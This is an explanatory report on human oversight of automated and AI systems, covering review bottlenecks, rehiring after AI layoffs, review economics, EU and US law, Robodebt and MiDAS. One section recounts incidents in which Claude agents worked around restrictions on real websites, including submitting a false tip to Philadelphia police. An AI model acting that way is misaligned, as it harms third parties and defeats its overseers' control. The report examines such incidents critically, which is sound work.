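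In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Both can be true because the first figure counts code and the second counts changes. If AI writes 95 lines of a 100-line change and an engineer rewrites the other five, AI has written 95% of the code, but a person has still contributed to the change. A company could therefore have AI write nearly all its code without fully automating any of its changes. At Google DeepMind, at most about 12% of changes could have been fully automated, and fewer if engineers also had to approve those.

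Agents are also submitting far more work for review. On GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, programmers propose changes to a project by opening pull requests, which the project can accept or reject. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that AI agents opened more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, compared with 17% in March. These figures don't show how many of the agents' requests anyone read or accepted.

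Reviewing AI output takes time. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 300 million work events, including code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms. The firms adopted coding agents at different times, which allowed comparisons between those that had them and those that didn't yet. Agents made programmers more productive, but much of the gain never reached the finished software. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. Human review was also the bottleneck in the Philippine hiring trial.

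Anthropic's internal use of AI is an extreme case. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents worked six hours interactively for every hour employees worked in August. Agents were idle for much of that time, since they spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for someone to respond (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*). Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

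Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents. The share of their Claude sessions spent managing agents in this way, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", rose from 10% to 22%. In the terms used for metros and aircraft, these employees are moving from approving each result towards watching a system, and may run into the problems Bainbridge described. Few companies use AI this heavily. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that it works, though the finding that agents wait for people doesn't obviously serve that interest.

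### One engineer and 535,000 lines

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner, the creator of the programming toolkit Bun, described how Claude converted the project into the programming language Rust. Converting the original code, about 535,000 lines, took 11 days with one engineer supervising. Anthropic owns Bun, so this too is a company's account of its own product.

The engineer can't have checked the result by reading it carefully. Reading 535,000 lines at one line a second, without pausing to think, would take about 149 hours, or 13 and a half hours on each of the 11 days. Supervision on this scale has to rely mostly on automatic tests. These suit a conversion unusually well because the old program already defines what the new one should do. With new software, someone must first decide what it should do.

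A large reduction in the number of people per unit of output is easy to confuse with full automation. If a code conversion once took ten engineers and now takes one, the labour has fallen by 90%, but a person still oversees every conversion, decides when the work is good enough and can stop it. Neither the labour saved nor the engineer's authority shows how well the engineer understands the code, and that understanding may matter most when the code fails a year later.

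Such reductions may not appear as layoffs. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less hiring.

### Posts that software removes

Social media platforms make far more decisions than people could approve one by one. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, they must explain each decision to remove or restrict a post and send the explanation to a public database, which opened in September 2023. Every entry records whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated, so in principle the database provides a count of decisions by level of automation, which other industries lack.

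Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, examined 353 million entries that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days. They found large differences in reported automation and many inconsistencies, the worst of them in X's entries. X marked its decisions as not automated, although it has said elsewhere that it uses automated tools. A ranking of platforms by automated share would therefore partly reflect how each platform interprets the question about automation.

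TikTok reported that it removed about 211 million videos worldwide in the first quarter of 2025. Software removed about 184 million of them, or 87%, without a moderator. TikTok restored about 7.5 million videos, or 3.6% of all removals, after further review. This isn't an error rate for the software, because people had removed some of the restored videos.

Reversal rates are much higher as a share of appeals than as a share of all removals. According to the European Commission, platforms reverse around three in ten contested decisions. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 20,000 users appeal and the platform restores 6,000 posts. It has reversed 30% of the contested decisions but only 0.6% of all removals. The true error rate is probably somewhere between the two, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but many of them don't.

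This is a kind of exception handling in which affected users, rather than the software, pick out the doubtful cases. The Act doesn't let platforms decide those appeals by software alone. The arrangement costs little because nobody reviews most removals, and it works tolerably because platforms can restore posts. It works less well for a news video restored a week late, and it doesn't catch harmful posts that the software wrongly leaves up, since their authors have no reason to complain.

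### A false tip to the police

An agent that acts on other people's websites can cause harm that its owner can't easily reverse. In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had met a restriction and found a way around it, whereas robotaxis and driverless metro trains stop and wait.

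In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam, and Anthropic described the impact of all the incidents as minimal. The police said it was "unacceptable" that two months passed before Anthropic detected and reported the tip.

The delay matters because an unsupervised agent can keep making the same mistake. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day on outside websites and one in 10,000 is harmful. After two months it will have taken about six harmful actions. A weekly audit that caught every harmful action would usually find the problem after the first or second one.

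Having a person approve all 1,000 actions would prevent more harm, but at a minute each, it would take nearly 17 hours of work a day. A firm could instead require approval only when the agent is about to submit a form or send a message. That would have stopped the police tip and still let the agent read without approval. Other software would have to enforce the restriction, because Claude had failed to respect restrictions in most of these cases.

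These incidents happened in tests and in Anthropic's own use, so they don't show how often agents misbehave for paying customers. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This prevents tests from sending another false tip, but it also makes them less like customers' use of the model.

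## Employer surveys and companies that rehired

Some companies have cut jobs because of AI and then hired again, and surveys suggest that many more have done so without announcing it. Usage records measure how much work people hand to AI, but not whether employers later want the staff back. In the two best-known cases of rehiring, the company kept its AI, although news stories often treat such cases as failures of automation.

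### Klarna kept its chatbot

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer-service chats in its first month. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and dealt with a request in under two minutes, compared with 11 before. In 2025 it began recruiting people for customer service again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted to Bloomberg that using a chatbot to cut costs had gone too far, as Bussewitz (2026) reports in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants…*

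A Klarna spokesperson quoted in *‘AI rebounding’* (Hong, 2026) said the company needed people for "complex, sensitive cases" and had directly hired a "small number" of highly skilled staff. In November 2025, months after the apparent reversal, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, over a fifth more than at the start. Klarna's customer base had also grown, so the increase doesn't show whether the assistant's share of the chats rose or fell.

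Klarna seems to have settled on exception handling, with more people handling the exceptions than it first planned. All of these figures come from the company, which was preparing to sell shares to the public for much of the period and so had a reason to emphasise savings.

### Ford's 350 engineers

Ford said in June 2026 that the automated systems it had increasingly relied on to check quality had not performed as well as expected. According to SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026), Charles Poon, a vice president, said the company had wrongly believed that introducing AI and giving it the design requirements would be enough. Over three years, Ford had hired, promoted or brought back about 350 veteran engineers to look for likely failures before parts reached the factory. Jim Farley, the chief executive, put the savings on warranties and recalls at "hundreds and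 hundreds of millions" of dollars.

Ford kept using the AI. A spokesperson told Bussewitz that AI, along with the engineers' expertise, had been an important part of the gains in quality. Farley's figure doesn't separate the two contributions.

The 350 is also not a count of people who lost their jobs to AI and were rehired, because it includes promotions and new hires, and some of the former employees may have retired or left for other jobs. Ford is better evidence that experienced people improve automated quality control than that companies undo AI layoffs. A faulty part can lead to a recall of many thousands of cars, so a few hundred engineers can pay for themselves by catching a handful of design mistakes.

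### A bank that reversed and a news site that did not

Commonwealth Bank of Australia is a clearer case of reversal. In 2025 it decided to cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls, then cancelled the cuts and called them an "error", as Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026) reports. The bank had claimed that the system was reducing the number of calls, which its union disputed. It restored the same jobs within weeks. But 45 is a very small number for a bank with tens of thousands of employees, and without a union the mistake might have taken longer to be discovered.

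In mid-2020 Microsoft ended the contracts of dozens of journalists who chose stories, headlines and pictures for its news site, MSN, and gave much of the work to software. Within days the software illustrated an article about one member of the pop group Little Mix with a photograph of another. Microsoft kept some editors of its own, but the replacement lasted. When CNN examined MSN in November 2023, it found that the site still relied heavily on automation and had promoted false and offensive stories.

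Microsoft had therefore kept using the software for more than three years, even though it didn't do the work especially well. A wrong photograph embarrasses Microsoft but costs it little money, whereas Ford has to recall vehicles over a wrong part. A company may accept worse results from AI indefinitely if most of the harm falls on other people, so the fact that an arrangement has lasted is only weak evidence that it works well.

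### How many workers say their employer asked them back

Four cases are too few to show how common reversals are. The most widely quoted figure comes from SHL, which sells tests that employers use to assess staff. In June and July 2026, it ran an online survey of 1,029 employed adults in the United States and 1,007 in the United Kingdom. It found that 19.1% of the Americans and 13% of the British had been replaced by AI and then asked to return, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026).

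Reports disagree about whether the 19% is a share of all American respondents or only of those replaced by AI. Hong's article uses the first reading in its text and the second in its headline. The first is almost certainly right. If the percentages refer to everyone surveyed, about 197 Americans and 131 British workers had this experience, which is 16% of the 2,036 respondents and matches SHL's combined figure. If they referred only to people replaced by AI, the combined figure would be 16% only if the two countries happened to have nearly equal numbers of such people.

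But the correct reading makes the result hard to believe. About 160 million people are employed in the United States, so 19.1% is roughly 30 million. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Companies can't have asked 30 million people back after laying off 208,000. Even if Goldman missed nine out of ten AI layoffs, SHL's figure would be about 15 times too high.

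Gallup also found far fewer cases. In early 2026 it asked unemployed Americans who had been laid off to give the main reason in their own words, and only 1% named AI. Workers don't always know why they lost their jobs, but this could hardly explain such a large gap.

Some of SHL's respondents may have counted a change of duties as being replaced, and others may have answered carelessly. Among those aged 18 to 24, 24% reported being replaced and asked back. Young adults' answers can be unreliable in online surveys that anyone can join. Pew Research Center reported in 2024 that 12% of respondents under 30 in this type of survey claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. If SHL used a similar panel, many of its positive answers could be false.

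SHL also surveyed only people with jobs. This excluded anyone AI had replaced who was still unemployed, so the survey would miss many of the replacements that lasted. Some people who were invited to return may also not have gone back. Among those asked back, 51% said they would want a substantial pay rise and 8% said they would refuse on any terms, but SHL doesn't report what employers agreed to.

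### What hiring managers report

In a July 2026 survey by the recruitment company Robert Half, 32% of American hiring managers whose organisations had eliminated positions because of AI said they later had to reinstate the same or similar ones. In Canada the share was 34%, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*.

The American managers gave several reasons, and Hong reports the most common:

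| Reason for reinstating the position | Share of managers who reinstated one |
|---|---|
| It needed institutional knowledge or context that AI lacked | 40% |
| It involved managing relationships | 39% |
| Demand for the business had increased | 39% |
| It needed more human oversight and quality control than expected | 38% |

A company may rehire because demand grew, even if its AI works as planned. If software does 80% of the work that ten people did, the company keeps two of them, and if the business then doubles, it needs four. Some of the reversals Robert Half reported are therefore probably signs of growth.

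On one page, Robert Half reports that three in ten managers who had eliminated positions after adopting AI later reinstated them, but on another it reports three in ten of all employers. In a 2025 survey by Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, 39% of business leaders said they had cut staff because of AI. If the same share applied to Robert Half's managers, about 12% of them would have cut and reinstated positions under the first wording, compared with 30% under the second.

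Even the correct figure is a percentage of managers, not jobs. Suppose 100 companies each cut 20 jobs, and 32 of them later bring back three jobs each. Robert Half would report a rate of 32%, but the companies would have restored 96 of the 2,000 jobs, or about 5%. The survey also implies that roughly two-thirds of managers whose organisations had cut positions had not reinstated any by July 2026, a finding that got much less attention.

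Careerminds, which sells services to companies making layoffs, found many more reversals. *AI rebounding will cost more* (Tilo, 2026) reports that 32.7% of surveyed organisations that made AI-led layoffs had rehired for between a quarter and a half of the roles, and another 35.6% for more than half. The combined share is over two-thirds, twice Robert Half's, even though Robert Half counted companies that reinstated a single position. The two surveys can't both describe typical employers. However, according to People Matters, 21.4% of Careerminds' respondents said automation had fully replaced the roles without causing operational problems.

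Careerminds surveyed 600 human-resources leaders who had made layoffs in the previous 12 months. Only 2.1% of respondents said their organisation had waited more than a year to rehire, but few of those layoffs were old enough for that to have happened, so the figure is weak evidence that reversals are quick.

All these firms could gain from the findings. Robert Half earns money when companies recruit, and SHL and Careerminds sell ways to assess staff before cutting jobs. Their commercial interest affects which questions they ask and which answers they publicise, though it doesn't make their data false.

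The research firms Gartner and Forrester disagree about what rehiring will cost. Gartner predicts that by 2029 employers will rehire 30% of the workers replaced by AI, probably at greater expense. Forrester expects employers to reverse half of AI layoffs quietly, and the jobs to return offshore or at much lower pay, according to The Next Web's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*. If Forrester is right, a job could count as restored without benefiting the person who lost it.

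### When companies blame AI

Counts of AI layoffs depend on the reasons that companies give. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks announced job cuts, recorded 121,401 that employers attributed to AI in the first ten months of 2026, more than double the 54,836 for all of 2025. If Goldman's count covers much the same announcements, about 85% of its 208,000 layoffs date from 2025 or later. Most are too recent for anyone to know whether the cuts will be permanent.

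A company can cite AI as the reason for layoffs when software already does the work, when managers expect it to do so later, or when they want to spend the wages on AI equipment. Nita Chhinzer, a management researcher at the University of Guelph, told Canadian HR Reporter that companies had made cuts before any savings had appeared. Rehiring after a cut based on expected savings shows that the forecast was wrong, but it is weak evidence about AI that had already taken over a job successfully.

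Some companies use AI as an excuse for layoffs. In a survey of 1,000 hiring managers by the job-search site Resume.org, 59% admitted emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than financial problems do, according to NJBIA's *Survey finds 6 in 10 companies make AI the scapegoat for layoffs*. Blaming AI for ordinary cuts inflates the number of AI layoffs. It also inflates the number of reversals, because a company that hires again when its finances improve seems to have reversed an automation that never took place.

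Employers may answer differently on official forms than in surveys. In March 2025 New York State began asking companies that file mass-layoff notices whether automation was a cause, and in the first few months none said yes. They may have been avoiding bad publicity, or AI may not have been the real reason for their cuts.

Press coverage adds further errors. Information Age lists IBM among the companies that reversed course, saying it cut 8,000 workers for automation in 2023 and rehired some. But that year IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said the company would slow or pause hiring for back-office jobs, and that AI could replace about 7,800 of them over five years. In 2025 Krishna said AI had replaced the work of a couple of hundred human-resources staff while IBM hired more programmers and salespeople. The story of 8,000 layoffs and rehiring probably came from the 2023 forecast.

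Reporters are more likely to cover a company that reverses its cuts than one whose software keeps working, which biases published cases toward overstating how often replacement fails. Companies also have reasons to hide reversals. Lucy Beaumont, an SHL executive, told Bussewitz that shareholders may have welcomed the original cuts, leaving managers reluctant to admit a mistake. This biases published cases in the opposite direction, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

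### Replacement without layoffs

Many companies may be replacing people with AI by leaving jobs unfilled. In a Resume.org survey, 9% of managers said AI had fully replaced certain roles, while 45% said it had partly reduced the need for new hires, according to *The Great Turnover* (2026). If 15% of a company's staff leave each year and it doesn't replace them, a department of 100 shrinks to about 61 in three years. Because the company has announced no layoffs and has no laid-off staff to rehire, any later recruiting looks like ordinary hiring.

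Managers' expectations of job cuts are a poor substitute for records of actual cuts. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount, but only 14% reported a reduction a year later. In 2026, 39% expected one in the following year. Slow adoption probably explains part of the shortfall, though some companies may have produced more with the same staff instead of cutting jobs.

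### How to measure the reversal rate

A proper measure would start from a complete list of the jobs that a large sample of employers cut or left unfilled, with the reason recorded at the time. Researchers would also need to know whether AI was already doing the work. They would then follow each job for at least two or three years to check whether the employer had restored the work under another job title, through a contractor or in another country. They would need to count hours and pay as well as jobs, because ten full-time jobs might return as only two part-time ones.

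The study would also need a comparison group, because companies rehire people after ordinary layoffs. The analytics firm Visier found that about 5.3% of laid-off workers typically return to their former employer, according to People Matters' *Just 5% of firms profit from AI*. If, within two years, employers restored 12% of the posts they had cut for AI and 7% of similar posts they had cut for other reasons, only the difference of five percentage points would be evidence that AI had fallen short.

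Payroll companies and tax authorities already have much of the information on jobs, hours and pay, but their records don't show what the software does. Employers would have to report that, ideally before they knew whether the replacement had worked.

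## Liability, legal duties and official inquiries into automated decisions

A human check is worth paying for when the errors it prevents would have cost more than the check. Suppose a share p of an AI system's outputs are wrong, reviewers catch a share c of those, each review costs k, and each error that gets through costs the firm L. Reviewing every output then pays if

L > k / (p × c)

If 1% of outputs are wrong, reviewers catch 60% of those errors and each review costs $3, review saves money when an error costs more than $500. If the system improves until only 0.1% of its outputs are wrong, that threshold rises to $5,000, so a firm could stop checking its smaller cases simply because the software got better. The real threshold is probably higher, since reviewers who rarely see a mistake tend to become less alert. If they caught only 30% of the errors, the threshold would be $10,000.

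Reviewers also change some correct outputs. If they wrongly override 0.5% of them, and each wrongful override costs as much as a missed error, the error cost above which review pays for itself rises from $500 to about $2,860 at a 1% error rate. At a 0.1% error rate, reviewers would introduce about eight errors for each one they caught, so review would not pay for itself however expensive errors were. A wrongful override may do less harm than a missed error, for example if it only delays a payment. If it costs a tenth as much, review at the lower error rate pays for itself only when an error costs more than about $30,000.

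Firms can often do better by reviewing only some cases. Suppose the software can pick out the most doubtful 10% of cases, and these contain 80% of its errors. At an overall error rate of 1%, 8% of the doubtful cases are wrong, and reviewing them saves money when an error costs more than $62.50 (ignoring correct decisions that reviewers wrongly override). For the other 90% of cases, the threshold is $2,250. When an error costs between $62.50 and $2,250, reviewing only the doubtful cases is cheaper than reviewing all cases or none.

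The loss in this calculation is the firm's own, which may be much smaller than the harm to the customer. If a wrongly refused claim costs a customer $2,000, but only one customer in ten complains successfully, the firm expects to lose $200 and has no financial reason to spend more than that on preventing the error. Legislators can change this by making firms pay for more of the harm or by requiring a human check whatever it costs.

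A firm may also want a human reviewer to take the blame for errors. Suppose one decision in 10,000 leads to a lawsuit that costs the firm $50,000, or $10,000 if it can show that a qualified person approved the decision. The approval then saves an average of $4 per decision, which justifies a $3 review even if the reviewer never catches an error. Shifting blame works better with outside professionals who carry their own insurance than with ordinary employees, because employers are usually liable for their employees' mistakes at work.

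### European limits on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law's own examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the firm must still let people ask for human intervention and contest the result. A lender may therefore be able to automate every initial decision and employ people only to handle objections, much as social media platforms do with removed posts.

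A firm might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee confirm each result. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score but would not explain how it weighted her data, because it regarded the weighting as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, since its customers chose whom to lend to. The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law. The lender could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA would not have to explain it if the lender alone had made a decision.

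The European court ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, so the nominal role of people at the bank made no difference. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, adds that the court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

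The ruling does not specify how often a reviewer must disagree with a score. Under guidance that European regulators adopted in 2018, the test is whether the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test in 2023 in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had made the decisions, but the court found that their role was not much more than symbolic.

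Article 22 of the GDPR may change. In a position paper, the digital-rights group EDRi (2026) objected that proposed amendments would make the article weaker than a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among EU governments had dropped this change.

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies design AI systems. It applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring, credit assessment and medical devices. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the amended text of the Act's rule on human oversight, companies must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names.

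None of this requires a person to approve each output, so a firm could comply with a human-on-the-loop arrangement. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features: no one may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although governments can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84% if their errors are independent.

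Article 14 does not apply yet, so there are no compliance records to show whether it improves decisions. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The first date was originally 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it in July, as the National Law Review reports. It did so partly because the bodies writing the technical standards had missed their deadlines.

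### An American rule on who may refuse treatment

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but some states require a professional to make certain decisions. Since January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120) has barred health insurers from using AI to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other qualified health professional must make that judgement, taking account of the patient's own records. The law is aimed at refusals because wrongly refusing care can injure a patient, while wrongly approving it mostly costs the insurer money.

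A rule that a person must make the decision can't ensure that they look carefully. In 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, after software flagged mismatches between diagnoses and treatments. Cigna disputed ProPublica's description of the process. If the figures are right, doctors approved every refusal but can't have read the patients' files. At that speed, a reviewer earning $150 an hour costs five cents a case. Unless the firm checks how many errors the review catches, the break-even calculation makes it look worthwhile even when errors cost very little.

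### A chatbot's promise

Companies can also be liable when no employee was involved. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares for travelling to a grandmother's funeral. The chatbot said that customers could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay the difference.

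In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not responsible for what its website's chatbot had told Moffatt, a customer. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, and that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

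This was a small-claims decision, so it does not bind other courts, and the facts were simple because Moffatt had kept a screenshot. But the reasoning applies ordinary rules about careless statements, which many legal systems share. Under those rules, a company that replaces staff with an automated system is still liable for its mistakes, and it no longer has the employee who might have noticed them.

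If each error costs C$812, reviewing every chatbot reply would rarely save money. With the earlier catch rate and a review cost of C$3, it would do so only if more than about one reply in 160 contained an error that led to a payout. Air Canada could fix a wrong answer about its fares much more cheaply by correcting the chatbot once.

### Robodebt

The public failures best documented in official records involve government benefits. Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for welfare overpayments by comparing the income recipients had reported each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records. Previously, compliance officers who found a mismatch could ask employers for payslips to work out what a person had earned and when. Under Robodebt, the department dropped that step and told recipients to explain the mismatch themselves, sometimes several years later. If they did not, the department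 spread the income in the tax record evenly across the period.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging spreads those earnings over the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. The person therefore appears to have concealed A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits, and receives a bill.

The Federal Court of Australia, approving a settlement in 2021, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$750 million of this from 381,000 of them. The scheme has no single error rate. Every debt based only on averaging was legally invalid, though some of the people may have owed a different amount. In early 2017 the government said that about a fifth of those who received a first letter owed nothing.

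The scheme started in July 2015 and became largely automated the following year. A royal commission reported in 2023 that a department's own lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would not comply with the law. Journalists were reporting false debts by the end of 2016. Despite these warnings, the government relied solely on averaging until November 2019, when it again required other evidence of a person's income. Shortly afterwards it conceded a court case, and it then refunded the money it had collected and cancelled the remaining debts.

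Adding someone to approve each debt would not have solved the problem. In the scheme's first year, staff handled the cases manually and still used averaging. An employee who followed the department's instructions perfectly would have approved an invalid debt. The important step was obtaining the payslips, which contained information the software did not have.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The system compared claims with employers' records and, in many cases, issued fraud findings without staff involvement. It sent questions to people's online accounts, which many no longer used because their benefits had ended. Those who did not reply in time could automatically receive a fraud finding, with a penalty of up to four times the disputed benefits.

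The agency later reviewed the system's decisions:

| How the agency made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Wrong findings |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

These percentages imply about 44,000 false findings of fraud. The agency ended fully automatic findings in about August 2015, after 22 months, but took another two years to complete the review. It refunded about $21 million. Michigan law now bars the agency from finding fraud solely because a computer identified a discrepancy. An employee must first examine the facts and independently decide that the person acted intentionally.

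The lower error rate in the second row suggests that staff prevented some false accusations. But the cases that reached them may have been different, so we can't attribute the gap of 41 percentage points to human involvement. An error rate of 44% is also unacceptable for accusations of fraud. Staff worked from the same records and the same assumption that a discrepancy was suspicious.

Neither agency faced the costs assumed in the break-even formula. A benefits agency that makes a false accusation may collect money, at least until a court intervenes, whereas a private firm may lose a customer. Australia's government had budgeted for large savings from Robodebt, and Michigan charged penalties on top of the benefits it reclaimed. Errors that bring in revenue are easy to overlook, and many of the recipients, who were best able to notice them, could not afford a lawyer.

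### Reviewers who cannot do what the law asks

Both governments responded by putting people back into the process, and many laws now require human involvement from the start. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Often people cannot, and they accept wrong recommendations and override correct ones, as the students who adjusted an algorithm's predictions did. Explaining the algorithm's reasoning to them has not reliably helped.

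Green also argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. An agency that could not justify using a flawed algorithm alone may be able to buy it once a person is nominally in charge. The agency and the vendor can then blame mistakes on the person who used it. Green proposes that an agency should first have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the planned oversight works in tests, and that the public should be able to review this evidence before the agency goes ahead.

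The evidence behind Green's first argument is good, but it doesn't show that human review always fails. The Swedish radiologists working with AI missed no more cancers than two radiologists working without it. Green's proposal allows for such cases because it would require evidence about the particular arrangement. But the proposal would be slow and expensive to carry out, and an agency could reasonably ask why it should have to test human oversight of software when it never tested the earlier human decisions.

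Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure over which they had little control. This protects the system's reputation and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447, where public accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the design of the systems that had confused them.

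In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Federal investigators blamed the safety driver's inattention, but they also criticised Uber's weak safety culture and its failure to guard against operators becoming complacent. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against the company. The driver, who had the least power to change how the tests were run, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber reached a financial settlement with the victim's relatives.

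Legislators can shift responsibility from a system's user to a company. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how a car drives while an authorised self-driving system is in control, and makes a company responsible for the system instead. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada had no employee to blame and tried unsuccessfully to blame its chatbot.

### How to design a better check

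Researchers who defend human oversight mostly accept this criticism of the usual arrangements and argue for changing them. Sarah Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), say that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to stay attentive, and the right intentions. A doctor who approves a case every 1.2 seconds plainly lacks access to the relevant facts. Staff at the Michigan agency may have lacked it too, since their records came from the system they were supposed to question.

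Firms can keep reviewers thinking by having them record their own judgement before they see the AI's. In an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021), this and similar methods reduced people's reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did. Participants liked the most effective methods least, which may be a problem for a firm whose reviewers would have to use them all day.

Firms can also plant known errors among the real cases. Airport security services do this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags and telling the screener afterwards. For a reviewer who sees 50 outputs a day and meets a real error only about once a month, one planted error a day takes 2% more time and gives the reviewer something to find. The firm can also use planted errors to estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch, which it otherwise has to guess. With ten reviewers, it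 could estimate a catch rate of 60% to within about seven percentage points after a month. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the estimate could be too high.

Better review usually costs more. Suppose 1% of decisions are wrong, and doubling the cost of a review from $3 to $6 raises the share of errors caught from 60% to 90%. The extra $3 is then worth spending only if an error costs more than $1,000. A firm that uses reviewers mainly to have someone to blame has no reason to spend it. Regulators could make that harder to do by asking firms what share of errors their reviewers catch, as measured, instead of asking for evidence that a reviewer was present.

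### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 Utah allowed an AI system, Nolla Health's acne app, to write new prescriptions, on terms that reduce human review in stages. The state can suspend some of its rules for a company for up to 12 months at a time to learn whether the rules should change. The app asks adults about their acne, scans their faces and chooses a treatment from a short approved list of creams and gels. It cannot prescribe pills, and it must refuse or refer severe cases and patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding.

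ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's description of the stages:

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' role | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two approve every prescription beforehand | Human in the loop |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One reviews every prescription afterwards, at least weekly | Full automation with complete audit |
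| 3 | Later patients | One reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or referral | Full automation with partial audit |

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the same intervals in the state's rules for pilots of this kind. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a report in a medical publication, instead describes one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third. In both accounts, approval comes first, then complete review after the event, then review of samples.

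The software has to pass a period of human review before it can work alone. To advance, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written permission from the state. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. If a severe adverse event occurs, it must be reported to regulators within 24 hours, and every prescription then needs a physician's approval again.

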